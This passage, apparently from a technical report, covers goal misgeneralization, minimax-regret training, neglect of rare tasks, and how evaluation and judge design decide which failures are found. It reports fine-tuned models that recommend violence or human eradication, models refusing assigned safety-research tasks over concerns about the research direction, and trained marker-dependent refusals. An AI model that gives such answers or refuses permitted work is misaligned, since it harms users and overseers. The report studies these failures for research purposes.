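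*Minimax regret* training uses this difference. It looks for the policy with the lowest worst-case regret across mixtures of levels. In practice, a second program, the adversary, searches for levels where the mouse's regret is high and supplies them for training. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary should supply more such levels until the mouse learns to follow the cheese.

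Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the best on minimax regret is also within ε of the best possible reward in deployment, whatever β is. The mouse can see the whole maze, so a single policy could take the best route in every level and have zero regret. A policy within ε of the best on minimax regret therefore has a regret of at most ε under every mixture, including the one in deployment. Conversely, any policy within ε of the best reward under every mixture is also within ε of the best on minimax regret.

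Training for subpopulation shift similarly aims to reduce the loss on the worst group. But minimizing regret is different from maximizing the lowest reward. If walls block the mouse from the cheese, every policy earns 0, so the level has the lowest possible reward but no regret. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained on low-reward levels instead, about 80% of the levels their adversary stored were unsolvable in most runs, and the mouse did badly even when the cheese was in the corner.

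The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The designers must be able to train on the distinguishing levels once the adversary finds them, though they don't need to know which levels those are or what the proxy goal is. The reward must also be correct on those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such unusual cases, and an adversary could then concentrate training on the designers' mistake. Finally, training must come within ε of the best worst-case regret, which is much harder than coming within ε of the best average.

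Regret also measures lost reward, which may or may not involve harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that measuring the shortfall from the best possible result cannot distinguish disappointing outcomes from damaging ones. They propose comparing a system's results with what would happen if nobody deployed it. A mouse sitting in an empty corner has the highest possible regret but has made nothing worse.

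### From CoinRun to the grid worlds

The experiments build on earlier work with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels. When the researchers moved it to random places, the trained character generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. They also made it possible to pass through the end wall, and the character kept going in all 114 episodes where it reached the wall, so "move right" described its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

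Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of networks, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. When that share was only 2%, the networks missed the coin far less often, and larger shares reduced the failure further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later described 2% as enough to prevent the failure, but the original paper reports only a great improvement. Even networks trained without any such levels missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see it would have.

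Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested much smaller shares, from 0.001% to 10%, along with 0% and 100% for comparison. They built three games on a 13-by-13 grid and tested the trained networks almost entirely on distinguishing levels, so β was close to 100%. For standard training, they drew levels at random from a fixed mixture.

| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share at which standard training succeeded |
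|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese away from the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish in different places | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10% |

The thresholds are high compared with the shares of many rare tasks. In two of the three games, one distinguishing level in a hundred was not enough.

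The researchers checked whether the networks were pursuing the proxy or just failing by measuring their performance on ordinary levels and the proxy reward they would have earned on distinguishing levels. When standard training failed, the networks still did well on ordinary levels, and on distinguishing levels they reached the corner or the dish. The evidence from the keys game is less direct because a proxy reward is hard to define there, so the researchers instead counted the keys the mouse was carrying. Networks that did badly tended to carry more keys.

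Networks can also fall between learning to go to the corner and learning to go to the cheese. With the cheese placed at different positions in a single maze, networks trained with a larger α reached it in more positions, and some missed it in only a few.

### Where regret-based training worked

The experiments compared two kinds of adversary. Prioritized level replay stored levels where the mouse's regret was high and reused them. ACCEL did the same but also made small changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall, to produce similar ones. In the main experiments, these changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

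To calculate regret, each adversary needed to know the best possible reward in a level. The researchers either computed this exactly or estimated it from the highest reward the mouse had earned there. Exact calculation is possible in a small maze but usually isn't in a more realistic setting.

In the corner game, every regret-based method worked at an α of 1%, where standard training failed. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games at every α above zero, down to 0.001%. The simpler adversary with estimated regret was the least robust of the regret-based methods overall.

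In the keys game, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than standard training. Distinguishing levels in this game have few chests, so the mouse seldom earned a high reward in them by chance. The estimate of the best possible reward therefore stayed too low, and levels where the mouse did badly appeared to have little regret. An adversary that relies on a model's past successes can overlook a task because the model has never done it well.

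The adversaries also had few distinguishing levels to use when α was very small, and none when it was zero. ACCEL succeeded at zero only when it was allowed to move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, which let it create distinguishing levels itself.

Training for longer is a simpler way to give the mouse more experience of rare levels. When standard training in the dish game was extended from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion, the mouse gradually stopped going for the dish at an α of 0.1%. At lower shares the benefit shrank, and standard training still did not match what most regret-based methods had achieved in 200 million steps. This fits Theorem 1, since longer training should reduce ε, and a smaller ε leaves less room for the proxy.

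### Possible is not the same as likely

Theorem 1 establishes that a policy with the wrong goal can count as nearly optimal. The policy that always seeks the cheese also counts as nearly optimal, so the theorem doesn't establish how often training will find the wrong one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a similarly general result about what may happen when training leaves two goals indistinguishable. A system trained on an evaluator's judgements may learn to predict the evaluator instead of being honest, even if every judgement in training was correct.

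In the dish game, the way the network received information affected how likely it was to learn the proxy. The network received the maze as a stack of grids, with the cheese marked on one grid and the dish on six. The researchers had added the extra copies to make the dish easier to learn. When they marked the dish on only one grid, even standard training was fairly robust at small values of α, even though the share of distinguishing levels and the true reward were unchanged.

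A network can also learn a proxy before the intended goal because the proxy is simpler. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained networks on a version of the corner game without inner walls. A typical network began by moving up or left at random. It then learned to head for the corner, passing through the cheese when that was on the way, and only later went straight to the cheese. One such network went through the corner stage even though the cheese started in a random place in about two thirds of its episodes.

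Elliott and colleagues explain this order with a theory of an idealized learner that balances regret against complexity. After n episodes, a policy's regret counts in proportion to n, while its complexity counts only in proportion to log n. A simple policy with more regret can therefore win early on and lose later. The change comes at the value of n where

n / log n = (difference in complexity) / (difference in regret)

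Halving α, the share of distinguishing levels, also halves the difference in regret between the two policies, because they differ only on those levels. If the difference in complexity stays the same, the right-hand side doubles. When it rises from 100 to 200, for example, the change takes more than twice as long, coming after about 1,460 episodes instead of about 650. These figures only illustrate the formula, and exactly how the idealized learner relates to ordinary training remains an open problem. "Complexity" here refers to the policy a network has learned, so a very large network can still be at the corner stage.

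Some rare levels may matter more than others. In a follow-up paper, *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) removed a small set of starting positions from training. In these positions, the cheese was close to the corner but the mouse could not reach it by moving only up and left, for example because the cheese was just below the corner and the mouse started on the top row. Without them, 67 of 100 networks learned to seek the cheese, compared with 96 of 105 under normal training and 89 of 100 when the researchers removed other positions. The share α would not capture this difference because it treats all distinguishing levels alike.

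Earlier training also affects what a network pursues. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 networks to find objects of a particular colour and shape, most of them on two different objects in turn, and then offered each network pairs of objects in new mazes. The choices were fairly consistent. In about 90% of the pairs, a single score for each object predicted which one a network would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. But in the paper on CoinRun, a network trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. What a network pursues seems to depend on the details of its training and inputs, so a rule such as "shape matters more than colour" may not hold in other settings.

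### Where limited capacity comes in

Limited capacity can produce the shortfall ε. If a network is too small to represent the best policy, its average reward will stay below the best possible however long it trains. But ε can also come from short training or a poor optimizer, and Theorem 1 applies whatever the cause.

The experiments don't isolate the effect of capacity, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the same network design and size in each comparison. But their results suggest that capacity was not the main obstacle. With regret-based training or a larger α, networks of the same design learned to find the cheese and still did well on the common levels, where it was in the corner, so they had enough capacity to handle both kinds of level.

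The nine-neuron model from the earlier sections is different, because it can learn B's first feature only by dropping one of A's. The guarantee for minimax regret is weaker for a model like this, because the proof relies on one policy being the best in every level, and a small model may have no such policy available. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the result to a restricted set of policies, mainly to cover mazes that the mouse can only partly see, but the same mathematics can describe a network that is too small. The extended guarantee adds an allowance for regret that no available policy can avoid, so it is weak if that allowance is large.

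Suppose a small model can take only two forms. One does task A as well as possible but loses 0.9 on task B, and the other does B as well as possible but loses 0.3 on A. Minimax regret training selects the version that is good at B, because its worst loss is smaller. If B is rare and 99% of the questions are A, this version loses 0.297 on average, while the other would lose only 0.009. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) identifies a related problem. Once a policy has reached the lowest achievable worst-case regret, the adversary supplies only levels where regret cannot fall any further, so the policy can stop improving on other levels.

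Extra capacity doesn't always help when a model can use a shortcut. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) studied image classifiers on data with rare groups for which a usually reliable clue was misleading. Without upweighting those groups in training, models of every size did poorly on them. With upweighting, larger models made more errors than smaller ones on new examples from the groups. The larger models could memorize the exceptions and use the clue for everything else. Small models couldn't memorize the exceptions, so relying on the clue would have left them with a high training loss.

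Whether capacity-driven neglect looks like a wrong goal also depends on what the model does instead of the rare task. If the rare task is a separate skill, such as reading Amharic, a model without it may have nothing useful to fall back on, and its answers may look random. If the rare cases are exceptions to a common rule, a model that drops them can still apply the rule. Suppose 99% of a company's customers have 30 days to return a product, and the rest, at one small branch, have 14. A model with no room for the exception might confidently tell everyone they have 30 days, as if its goal were to describe the main policy. The small language model that lost the link between girls' names and "she" failed similarly, by falling back on "he".

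The company's model would fit Abdel Sadek and colleagues' description of a proxy because it follows a simple rule that works in nearly all of training and fails in the rare cases. The stricter definition of goal misgeneralization also requires that the model be capable of giving the 14-day answer. If a model of that size is too small to learn the exception, its behaviour resembles pursuit of the wrong goal, but it fails because it lacks the capability. If it could have learned the exception and learned the simpler rule anyway, it is in the same position as the mouse.

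## How does the choice of evaluation tasks decide which failures are found?

A test can reveal a model's neglect of a rare task only if it includes enough questions from that task and someone scores them separately. The choice of questions also affects what people call the failure, because researchers design some tests to measure skill and others to measure values.

### Four tests of the same model

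The overall score of the company's model depends on how many questions a test contains from each task. The table also shows the second model from the earlier example.

| Test set | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Task A only | 98% | 97% |
| Training shares (99% A, 1% B) | 97.07% | 97.00% |
| Equal shares | 51.5% | 97% |
| Task B only | 5% | 97% |

The first model looks sound on the first two tests, mediocre on the third and broken on the fourth. It also does better than the second model on the first two tests.

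Each score is correct for what it measures. The test that samples tasks at their training shares estimates how many customers will get a wrong answer if the mix of questions stays the same, while the test of task B estimates how often Amharic speakers will get one. A team would be wrong to read 97.07% as the chance that any particular customer will get a right answer.

The test with equal shares contains plenty of Amharic questions, but its single score can still hide the problem, because a model that got 51.5% right on both tasks would score the same.

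### How many questions it takes to notice

Suppose the company tests its model on randomly chosen questions. Each has a 1% chance of coming from B, so the chance that n questions include none from B is 0.99ⁿ. For 200 questions, that is about 13%. The company needs 299 questions for a 95% chance of including at least one from B.

The overall score won't reveal the problem either. With 200 questions, it typically varies by about 1.2 percentage points by chance, while getting all of B right instead of none of it adds only one point.

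Even if a B question appears and the model gets it wrong, one failure does not reveal a pattern. On average, a test of 200 questions produces about four wrong answers on A and two on B. Someone reading the six errors might notice that two are in Amharic, but might also notice that two concern refunds or that two came from the same city. Because the model also fails 2% of the time on A, isolated errors can turn up in any kind of question. If a test had one question for each of 100 small groups, and the model's true accuracy was 98% on all of them, there would still be an 87% chance that the model scored zero on at least one group.

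Repeated failures are much stronger evidence. If the model's accuracy in Amharic were really 98%, it would get both questions wrong in only one of every 2,500 two-question tests, and all three wrong in one of every 125,000 three-question tests. But a test with randomly chosen questions needs about 630 of them to have a 95% chance of including at least three from B.

Choosing the questions by task reduces the number needed. Twenty Amharic questions are enough to rule out even 50% accuracy if the model gets fewer than two right, because a model with 50% accuracy would score that low only about once in 50,000 tests. A random sample would need 2,000 questions to include twenty from B on average.

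### Reporting the worst task

Researchers often report *worst-group accuracy* alongside the average. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) defines it as the lowest accuracy a model achieves on any group:

worst-group accuracy = minimum over groups g of accuracy(g)

Here the groups are tasks, so the first model scores 5% and the second 97%. Changing the proportion of each task in the test does not change these figures, as long as each task has enough questions.

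*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) reports changes to the training method that raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task, while average accuracy stayed high. A team that looked only at average accuracy could have missed most of the improvement.

The lowest task score can also mislead when each task has few questions. Suppose a test has 100 tasks with ten questions each, and the model's true accuracy is 98% on every task. There is about an 80% chance that at least one task will score 80% or lower by chance. Reporting every task's score with its number of questions makes such results easier to spot, and also shows whether the model did badly on other tasks.

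The questions within a task also affect which failures are found. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), one training method had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the study's own method on the original data, but its performance fell by about 34.7% when the researchers changed the kinds of examples in the smallest group. Similarly, a model that does well on Amharic questions about refunds may not do as well on Amharic questions about repairs.

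### Tasks nobody has labelled

A team can report results by task only if it knows what the tasks are. If the company records each customer's branch and product but not their language, nobody will see a separate score for Amharic.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019) use the term *hidden stratification* for this problem, in which the data contain unrecognized subsets. They found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. These subsets tended to combine several features, including rarity, poor labels, subtle visual signs and misleading clues.

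Experts can look for such subsets by listing categories in more detail, or by checking a model's errors for patterns. According to *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), standard practice is only to compare scores across recorded attributes, such as patients' age and sex. This can miss a failure that doesn't correlate with any of them.

Software can also group similar examples without labels. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) used clustering to estimate a model's performance on its worst subset. On average, the estimate missed the true figure by less than half as much as the overall score did. A similar result for the company's model would put its worst cluster below about 51%. A score near 51% would be far above the true 5%, but low enough to prompt a closer look.

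*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to describe the skill that each test question requires, then groups the descriptions into a tree of broader and narrower skills. On a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, scored 75.1% on calculating combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on analysing geometry with trigonometry.

EvalTree applies a *binomial test* to each group of questions to separate weaknesses from stray errors. The test calculates how likely such a poor result would be if the model's true accuracy were at a chosen threshold. With a 90% threshold, one wrong answer out of one has a 10% probability, and two out of two have a 1% probability. Testing many groups will still produce some false alarms, and Zeng and colleagues leave users to allow for these when setting the threshold. The method could also miss the neglect of Amharic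 if it grouped questions by subject, because the Amharic questions would be scattered among the groups for refunds, deliveries and repairs.

Developers can also look for gaps before training. *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data* (Asgari Taghanaki, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that takes a developer's description of what a model should do and divides that goal into subgoals. A language model then rates, from 0 to 1, how well each training example supports each subgoal.

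To check whether the tool could detect missing material, the researchers deleted examples containing certain keywords. When they removed health-related bills from a collection of US legislation, the average score for healthcare terminology fell from 0.232 to 0.022, while the score for general summaries barely changed. Across six such deletions, the targeted subgoal's score fell by 9% to 91%, and no other subgoal's score fell by more than about 6%.

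Averaging scores across subgoals can hide a gap here too. Suppose each of the company's training examples scores 1 for its own language and 0 for the other. English then scores 0.99 and Amharic 0.01, but the average is 0.50. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues use an average of about that level as an example of one that looks reasonable.

A low score is only a warning, because a large model may learn from a 1% share what a small one cannot. The tool also can't score a subgoal that nobody lists. Later tests still need enough questions. When the researchers trained a model on data chosen with the tool, the subgoal that appeared to improve most had only nine test questions.

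### When the test changes how misaligned a model looks

Tests of misalignment depend on the choice of tasks in the same way. *Emergent misalignment* occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. In the first known case, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to recommend violence and advocate eradicating humanity.

Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment by asking a model open-ended questions and having another language model, the *judge*, score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

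Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built twelve test sets by combining three topics with four tasks. They misaligned one model on medical tutoring and had a second model learn from it. The second model gave misaligned answers 74.8% of the time on medical advice, 65.2% on medical tutoring, 45.2% on finance tutoring and 25.8% on sports summaries. A researcher could report that this model misbehaves about a quarter or three quarters of the time, depending on the test set.

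Across the experiments, misalignment spread more readily to new topics than to new tasks. A question about a risky investment leaves much more room for a harmful answer that still makes sense than a request to summarize a passage of mathematics does. When a language model rated prompts on how much room they left for such answers, without seeing any answers, the prompts it rated higher tended to produce more misalignment. A low rate of misalignment on summaries may therefore partly reflect the kind of task.

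The researchers found a sharper contrast in an artificial setting, where they designated one answer to each task "aligned" and another "misaligned". They trained a small model on misaligned answers to one task in one topic. The rate of misaligned answers to that task rose by 84 to 93 percentage points across all five topics. The rate hardly rose on one of the other tasks, so testing only that other task would have missed the problem.

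A short test can also miss particular kinds of misbehaviour. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of thirteen datasets. They compared the usual eight-question test with a set of 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, such as deception and discrimination. For each behaviour, they measured the increase as a fraction of the largest increase possible:

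shift = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

For example, a rise from 50% to 65.5% is a shift of 0.31. Across the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average score of 0.00 on the eight questions but an average shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Fine-tuning on one set of misaligned mathematics data also produced a score of 0.00, with a shift of 0.31 in deception.

The eight-question score still tracked the overall amount of misbehaviour well (rank correlation 0.84), but it was much less informative about which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The comparison is imperfect because the short test measures the final rate of misbehaviour and the longer one measures the change. Domingues and colleagues left out any behaviour with fewer than 100 usable items to limit noise.

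### When judges mistake inability for misalignment

The choice of judge and scoring rule can change the result even when the answers stay the same. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored one set of answers, the measured rate of misalignment ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether a score of exactly 30 counted as misaligned. On another set, changing only how a score of 30 was counted moved the rate from 26.9% to 42.0%. Using a weighted average of the judge's possible scores removed this sensitivity to the cutoff, because the average rarely fell exactly on 30.

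Evaluations often use few questions as well. Gupta and colleagues note that many studies of emergent misalignment use about 50 questions, and some use fewer than ten. They advise researchers to report how often a rare behaviour normally occurs and to discuss whether a handful of cases is statistically meaningful.

Judges can also mislabel incoherent answers. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on ordinary tasks and then gave them unsafe requests. Models that had learned to answer multiple-choice science questions with a single letter often gave single-letter answers to the unsafe requests too. Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for detecting unsafe content, labeled many of these meaningless answers unsafe.

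After fine-tuning on the science questions, one model's accuracy on them rose from 86.4% to 91.0%, but its measured rate of harmful answers rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. When the same model was fine-tuned on school mathematics problems with written solutions, the rate was only 7.0%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that the judge scored a lack of capability as a lack of safety. Results also depended on the choice of safety questions, since another model fine-tuned on school mathematics looked safer than before on one benchmark and less safe on another.

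Filtering out incoherent answers avoids this mistake but can hide a failure. If the company's model produced gibberish in Amharic, a test that counts only coherent answers would leave out most of B. Fluent but wrong answers would pass the filter, because the judge is usually told to ignore correctness when rating coherence. The judge would then have to decide whether each mistake was also misaligned.

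*We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a fluent mistake of this kind. After fine-tuning on customer support conversations, a model assured a user that it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet. The judge labelled the answer misaligned, but the post attributes it to a lack of knowledge about outlets. Giving the judge a description of the fine-tuning data and telling it to count only signs of a general change in the model's character lowered the measured rates of misalignment. The outlet answer is still dangerous, and it would count as misalignment under the broadest definition.

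In reply, a researcher who worked on the original emergent misalignment research distinguished between asking whether it exists and how strong it is. Reporting 15% instead of 5% may not matter much if the aim is to show that some answers are clearly misaligned, but it matters a great deal when comparing models, because one model may produce more answers that the judge misclassifies.

A model may also lack information because the test left it out. Gupta and colleagues examined DeceptionBench, a set of 150 scenarios for measuring deception, and found that 27 lacked a crucial fact in at least one version. In one, a client asks the model to show tax officials a certificate for a $50,000 donation. The judge's instructions state that the donation never took place, but the model's do not.

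Judges also flag some answers that are not misaligned. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), a judge flagged 85.1% of the answers that people considered misaligned and cleared 98.9% of the rest. At those rates, if 30% of a model's answers were misaligned, the judge would flag about 26% of all answers. If only 1% were misaligned, it would flag about 1.9%, and more than half of the flagged answers would be false alarms.

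### How a test can suggest its own label

Suppose the company's model scores 97.07% on a test with the same mix of tasks as its training data, then 5% on a test made only of Amharic questions. The model's error rate on Amharic questions is the same in both tests, even though the second test's very different mix makes distribution shift seem a natural explanation for the lower score.

Now suppose another team chooses Amharic questions about safety, such as whether a customer can open a charger while it is plugged in. The model guesses, as it does on questions about refunds, but some of its wrong answers are dangerous. If the team asks a judge to look for harmful answers, it will report the result as a rate of misalignment. A wrong answer about a refund may come from the same lack of knowledge, but people are more likely to call it a mistake.

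A test's purpose can also affect how people interpret a refusal. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes capability evaluations, which test what models can do, from alignment evaluations, which test whether they will misbehave given the opportunity. The institute placed three earlier Anthropic models in simulated research jobs and looked for attempts to sabotage safety work. It found none, but two models frequently refused certain tasks, citing concerns such as the direction of the research. A test of research skill might have counted the same refusals as failures.

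Researchers can reduce this confusion by measuring capability alongside misalignment. Domingues and colleagues flagged results where misalignment rose and average capability fell by more than five percentage points. Ministral-3-14B, which had the largest overall shift towards misalignment, lost 6.7 points, so some of the shift may reflect lost ability. But the failures a capability check finds also depend on its tasks. Their check covered science questions, school mathematics and following instructions, so it could miss a model's inability to answer questions in Amharic.

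## Which tests tell the explanations apart?

The company's model would score 5% on task B whether it lacked the skill or had the skill but did something else. Asking it more Amharic questions of the same kind won't show which is true. Developers need to make a change for which the explanations predict different results, for example to the model's size, its training data or the wording of the questions.

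| Test | Capacity went to task A | B questions changed after training | The model can do B but does something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure B on held-out training data | High error | Low error | High or low error |
| Enlarge the model, same mixture | B improves beyond some size | New questions may stay harder than old ones | B need not improve |
| Raise B's share, same size | B improves at a small cost to A | New questions may stay harder than old ones | B may improve at no cost to A |
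| Fine-tune briefly on B | Slow recovery, or fast recovery with losses on A | Fast recovery if new questions resemble old ones | Fast recovery, even on material left out of the fine-tuning |
| Look for B's features | Weak or missing | Present | Present |
| Study the wrong answers | Guesses, or answers that suit A | Answers that suited the old questions | Answers that serve another goal |
| Ask the model to judge its answers | It can't tell right from wrong | It can't tell on new questions | It may recognize the right answer |

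The middle column concerns new kinds of Amharic question. If only B's share changes, the error on B stays where it was.

### Measuring and retraining

Measuring B on held-out training data is the easiest test, and a high error there rules out a later change as the cause. The test can mislead if the held-out answers contain the same mistakes as the training data. Suppose all the Amharic documents give an outdated refund period. A model that learned it would score well on held-out questions and then fail with customers, which would make it look as if the questions had changed. An Amharic speaker would find the mistake by checking a sample of the answers.

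If capacity is the problem, a larger model trained on the same mixture should learn B, and the share of B needed for a model to learn it should fall as models grow. At the rate Gu and colleagues measured, if a model with 250 million parameters begins to learn B at a 5% share, one with 500 million should begin at about 2.25% and one with 1 billion at about 1%. The exact rate may differ for other tasks, but a steady trend across several sizes is much better evidence than one comparison. Faulty data would not produce this trend, since a larger model would only learn the mistakes more thoroughly.

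Larger models also learn more from each example, so a smaller model may fail before it has reached the limit of its capacity. Huang and colleagues therefore separate the loss a small model could remove with more data from the loss that would remain even with unlimited data. Developers can approximate this by training the small model for much longer. If its error on B keeps falling, it needed more training, but if the error levels off well above a larger model's, limited capacity is the more likely cause.

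Raising B's share while keeping the size fixed tests whether the model could have learned B from a different mixture. If capacity is scarce, performance on A should fall as B improves. In the nine-neuron model, raising B's share from 1% to 5% replaces A's ninth feature with B's first, which removes less than 1% of A's signal. Because the model loses the least valuable part of A, the company should look for the loss in uncommon English questions rather than in the English average.

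A larger share also means more examples of B, and either could explain a gain. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* treats the loss on a task as the sum of two terms:

c / x^b + k / (D × h)^a

Here x is the capacity the task receives, D is the total amount of training data, h is the task's share of that data, and the other letters are constants. Doubling h and doubling D both double the number of B examples, so they reduce the second term equally. Only doubling h also gives B more capacity. The company could train one model with B's share doubled and another for twice as long on new data in the original proportions. If only the model with the larger share improves on B, a shortage of examples is not the explanation. The improvement could still come partly from less forgetting, because a larger share also brings the B examples closer together in training.

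Upweighting can also fail because the data lacks variety. If the company has no new Amharic text, it can only increase the share by repeating the old text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), based on more than 2,000 training runs, found that repeating scarce data brought diminishing returns and that the best number of repetitions was as high as 15 to 20. If the model originally saw each document once, raising B from 1% to 30% in a run of the same length would show it each document about thirty times. A failure at that point could be due to either limited capacity or repetitive data.

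Training a model of the same size on B alone removes the competition from A. If that model still fails, it may be too small for B, or the data or software may be faulty, but A is not the cause.

### A skill the model stops using

A model can fail at one task after training on another even when both need the same skill. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built models that do this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They made two versions of each of 375 multiple-choice science questions, one marked "Distribution: A" and the other "Distribution: B", and fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to imitate two characters. Alice answers correctly when a question is marked A and refuses when it is marked B, and Bob does the reverse. Each character follows a *conditional policy*, a rule for responding that depends on the mark. Every reply begins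 with the character's name, so the researchers could see which policy the model was following.

After this stage, the model replied as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half, and its accuracy was 40% both on questions marked A and on questions marked B. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning on questions marked A, rewarding each correct answer. Its accuracy rose to 63% on those questions and fell to zero on questions marked B. Training on questions marked B instead had the opposite effect.

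The training had changed which policy the model followed. If w is the probability of following a policy and r is that policy's average reward on the training questions, the expected reward is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂

Bob refuses every question marked A and gets no reward, so moving probability from Bob to Alice raises R. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, in an idealized model whose policies stay fixed, the probability of any policy with less than the highest reward shrinks to zero. In the experiment, the model came to reply almost always as Alice, who refuses questions marked B.

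This model's scores resemble those of a model that has neglected B. But a lack of capacity can't explain the failure, because the model answers the same questions when they carry the other mark. Starting with a larger model didn't prevent the failure. The same procedure drove accuracy under one mark to zero in every run with Gemma 3 27B, which has about 27 times as many parameters.

More elaborate versions gave similar results. In one, the researchers used six marks and built twenty policies, each answering under three marks and refusing under the other three. Reinforcement learning on questions marked A, D and F brought accuracy on them to about 60% and lowered it to zero on B, C and E. In another version, the marks were years, and each policy refused questions dated after its own cutoff. Training on questions from 2025 and then 2026 improved accuracy on each of those years, but accuracy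 on 2027 stayed at zero. A developer who kept adding recent data would therefore fix each year's failure but still see the model fail on the following year's questions.

The researchers deliberately trained the refusals into these models and marked the questions explicitly, so the experiments show that such failures are possible, not that they are common. They also suggest testing ordinary models by keeping the problem and changing the cue. The company would learn more by changing something irrelevant, such as the layout of the message, than by asking the questions in English, which would remove the need to read Amharic. If accuracy jumped after the layout changed, the model must already have had the skill.

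### Why fine-tuning is ambiguous

Quick improvement after brief fine-tuning can mean that a model had the skill all along. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports that models that seemed to have lost some mathematical ability recovered it after training that covered only the format of answers. It also cites work in which models were briefly trained on loosely related data and regained knowledge that developers had apparently removed. In these cases, the fine-tuning is unlikely to have taught the models what they recovered.

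But a few hundred examples can also teach something new. The single neuron in the earlier account of forgetting can point towards A's feature or B's. Suppose it starts half a degree from A's, so it has learned almost nothing about B. With a learning rate of 0.01 and no A examples in between, about 230 B examples would turn it to 45 degrees, halfway to B's feature. The neuron had no hidden skill at B, and only the constant stream of A examples had stopped it from learning.

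A model that neglected B for lack of capacity can still recover quickly, because fine-tuning on B alone removes the competition. Huang and colleagues note that later training can still teach a small model a task it failed to learn from a mixture. If performance on A, measured before and after the fine-tuning, falls as B improves, the two tasks may be competing for the same capacity, although ordinary forgetting can also damage A in a model with spare capacity.

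Looking at which parts of the network change during fine-tuning doesn't settle which explanation is right. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) found, in two families of language models, that fine-tuning mostly reused and reweighted internal channels already associated with an ability. But a model that couldn't answer in Amharic before could learn to do so by recombining channels it uses for English and other languages.

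Changing only the instructions avoids part of the problem, because an instruction does not change the model's parameters. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) used this test on GPT-5, which was worse than the earlier GPT-4.1 at holding back advice in supportive conversations. An instruction to reflect and validate, and to advise only when asked, restored this restraint across 30 scenarios. The study concludes that GPT-5 still had the ability but its default behaviour suppressed it. An instruction can also supply information, so the company should leave out worked examples and facts that help with the answers.

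If instructions don't help, the company can fine-tune on one part of B and test on another. Suppose it trains the model on Amharic questions about refunds, and the model then correctly gives the opening hours of a particular branch. The model must have learned the hours in earlier training, but it may have learned them from English documents, in which case the fine-tuning taught it to connect Amharic questions with facts it already had.

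We can also compare the original model with a second one trained in the same way but without any Amharic. If both improve equally fast on the same fine-tuning examples, the original model learned little of use from the Amharic in its training. *Goal Misgeneralization* instead compares against a model trained from scratch, which also counts general skills learned from A. Both comparisons are reasonable, but only the first isolates the effect of the Amharic.

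Failure to recover is also hard to interpret. Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025) argue in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For* that a model can miss features a task needs even when the task was part of its training mixture. They cite experiments in which researchers trained models on images where a misleading clue was 99% correlated with the right label, then retrained only the last layer on balanced data. Accuracy reached 94% on one set of images and 81% on another, compared with 97% and 90% for models trained directly on balanced data.

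Retraining the last layer can't add features, so the gap suggests that some were missing. The paper argues that gentle fine-tuning of the whole network has nearly the same limit, because parameters that barely change can do little more than reweight existing features. Longer fine-tuning could add new features, but the test would then measure what the model can learn rather than what it already knew.

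### Looking for B's features

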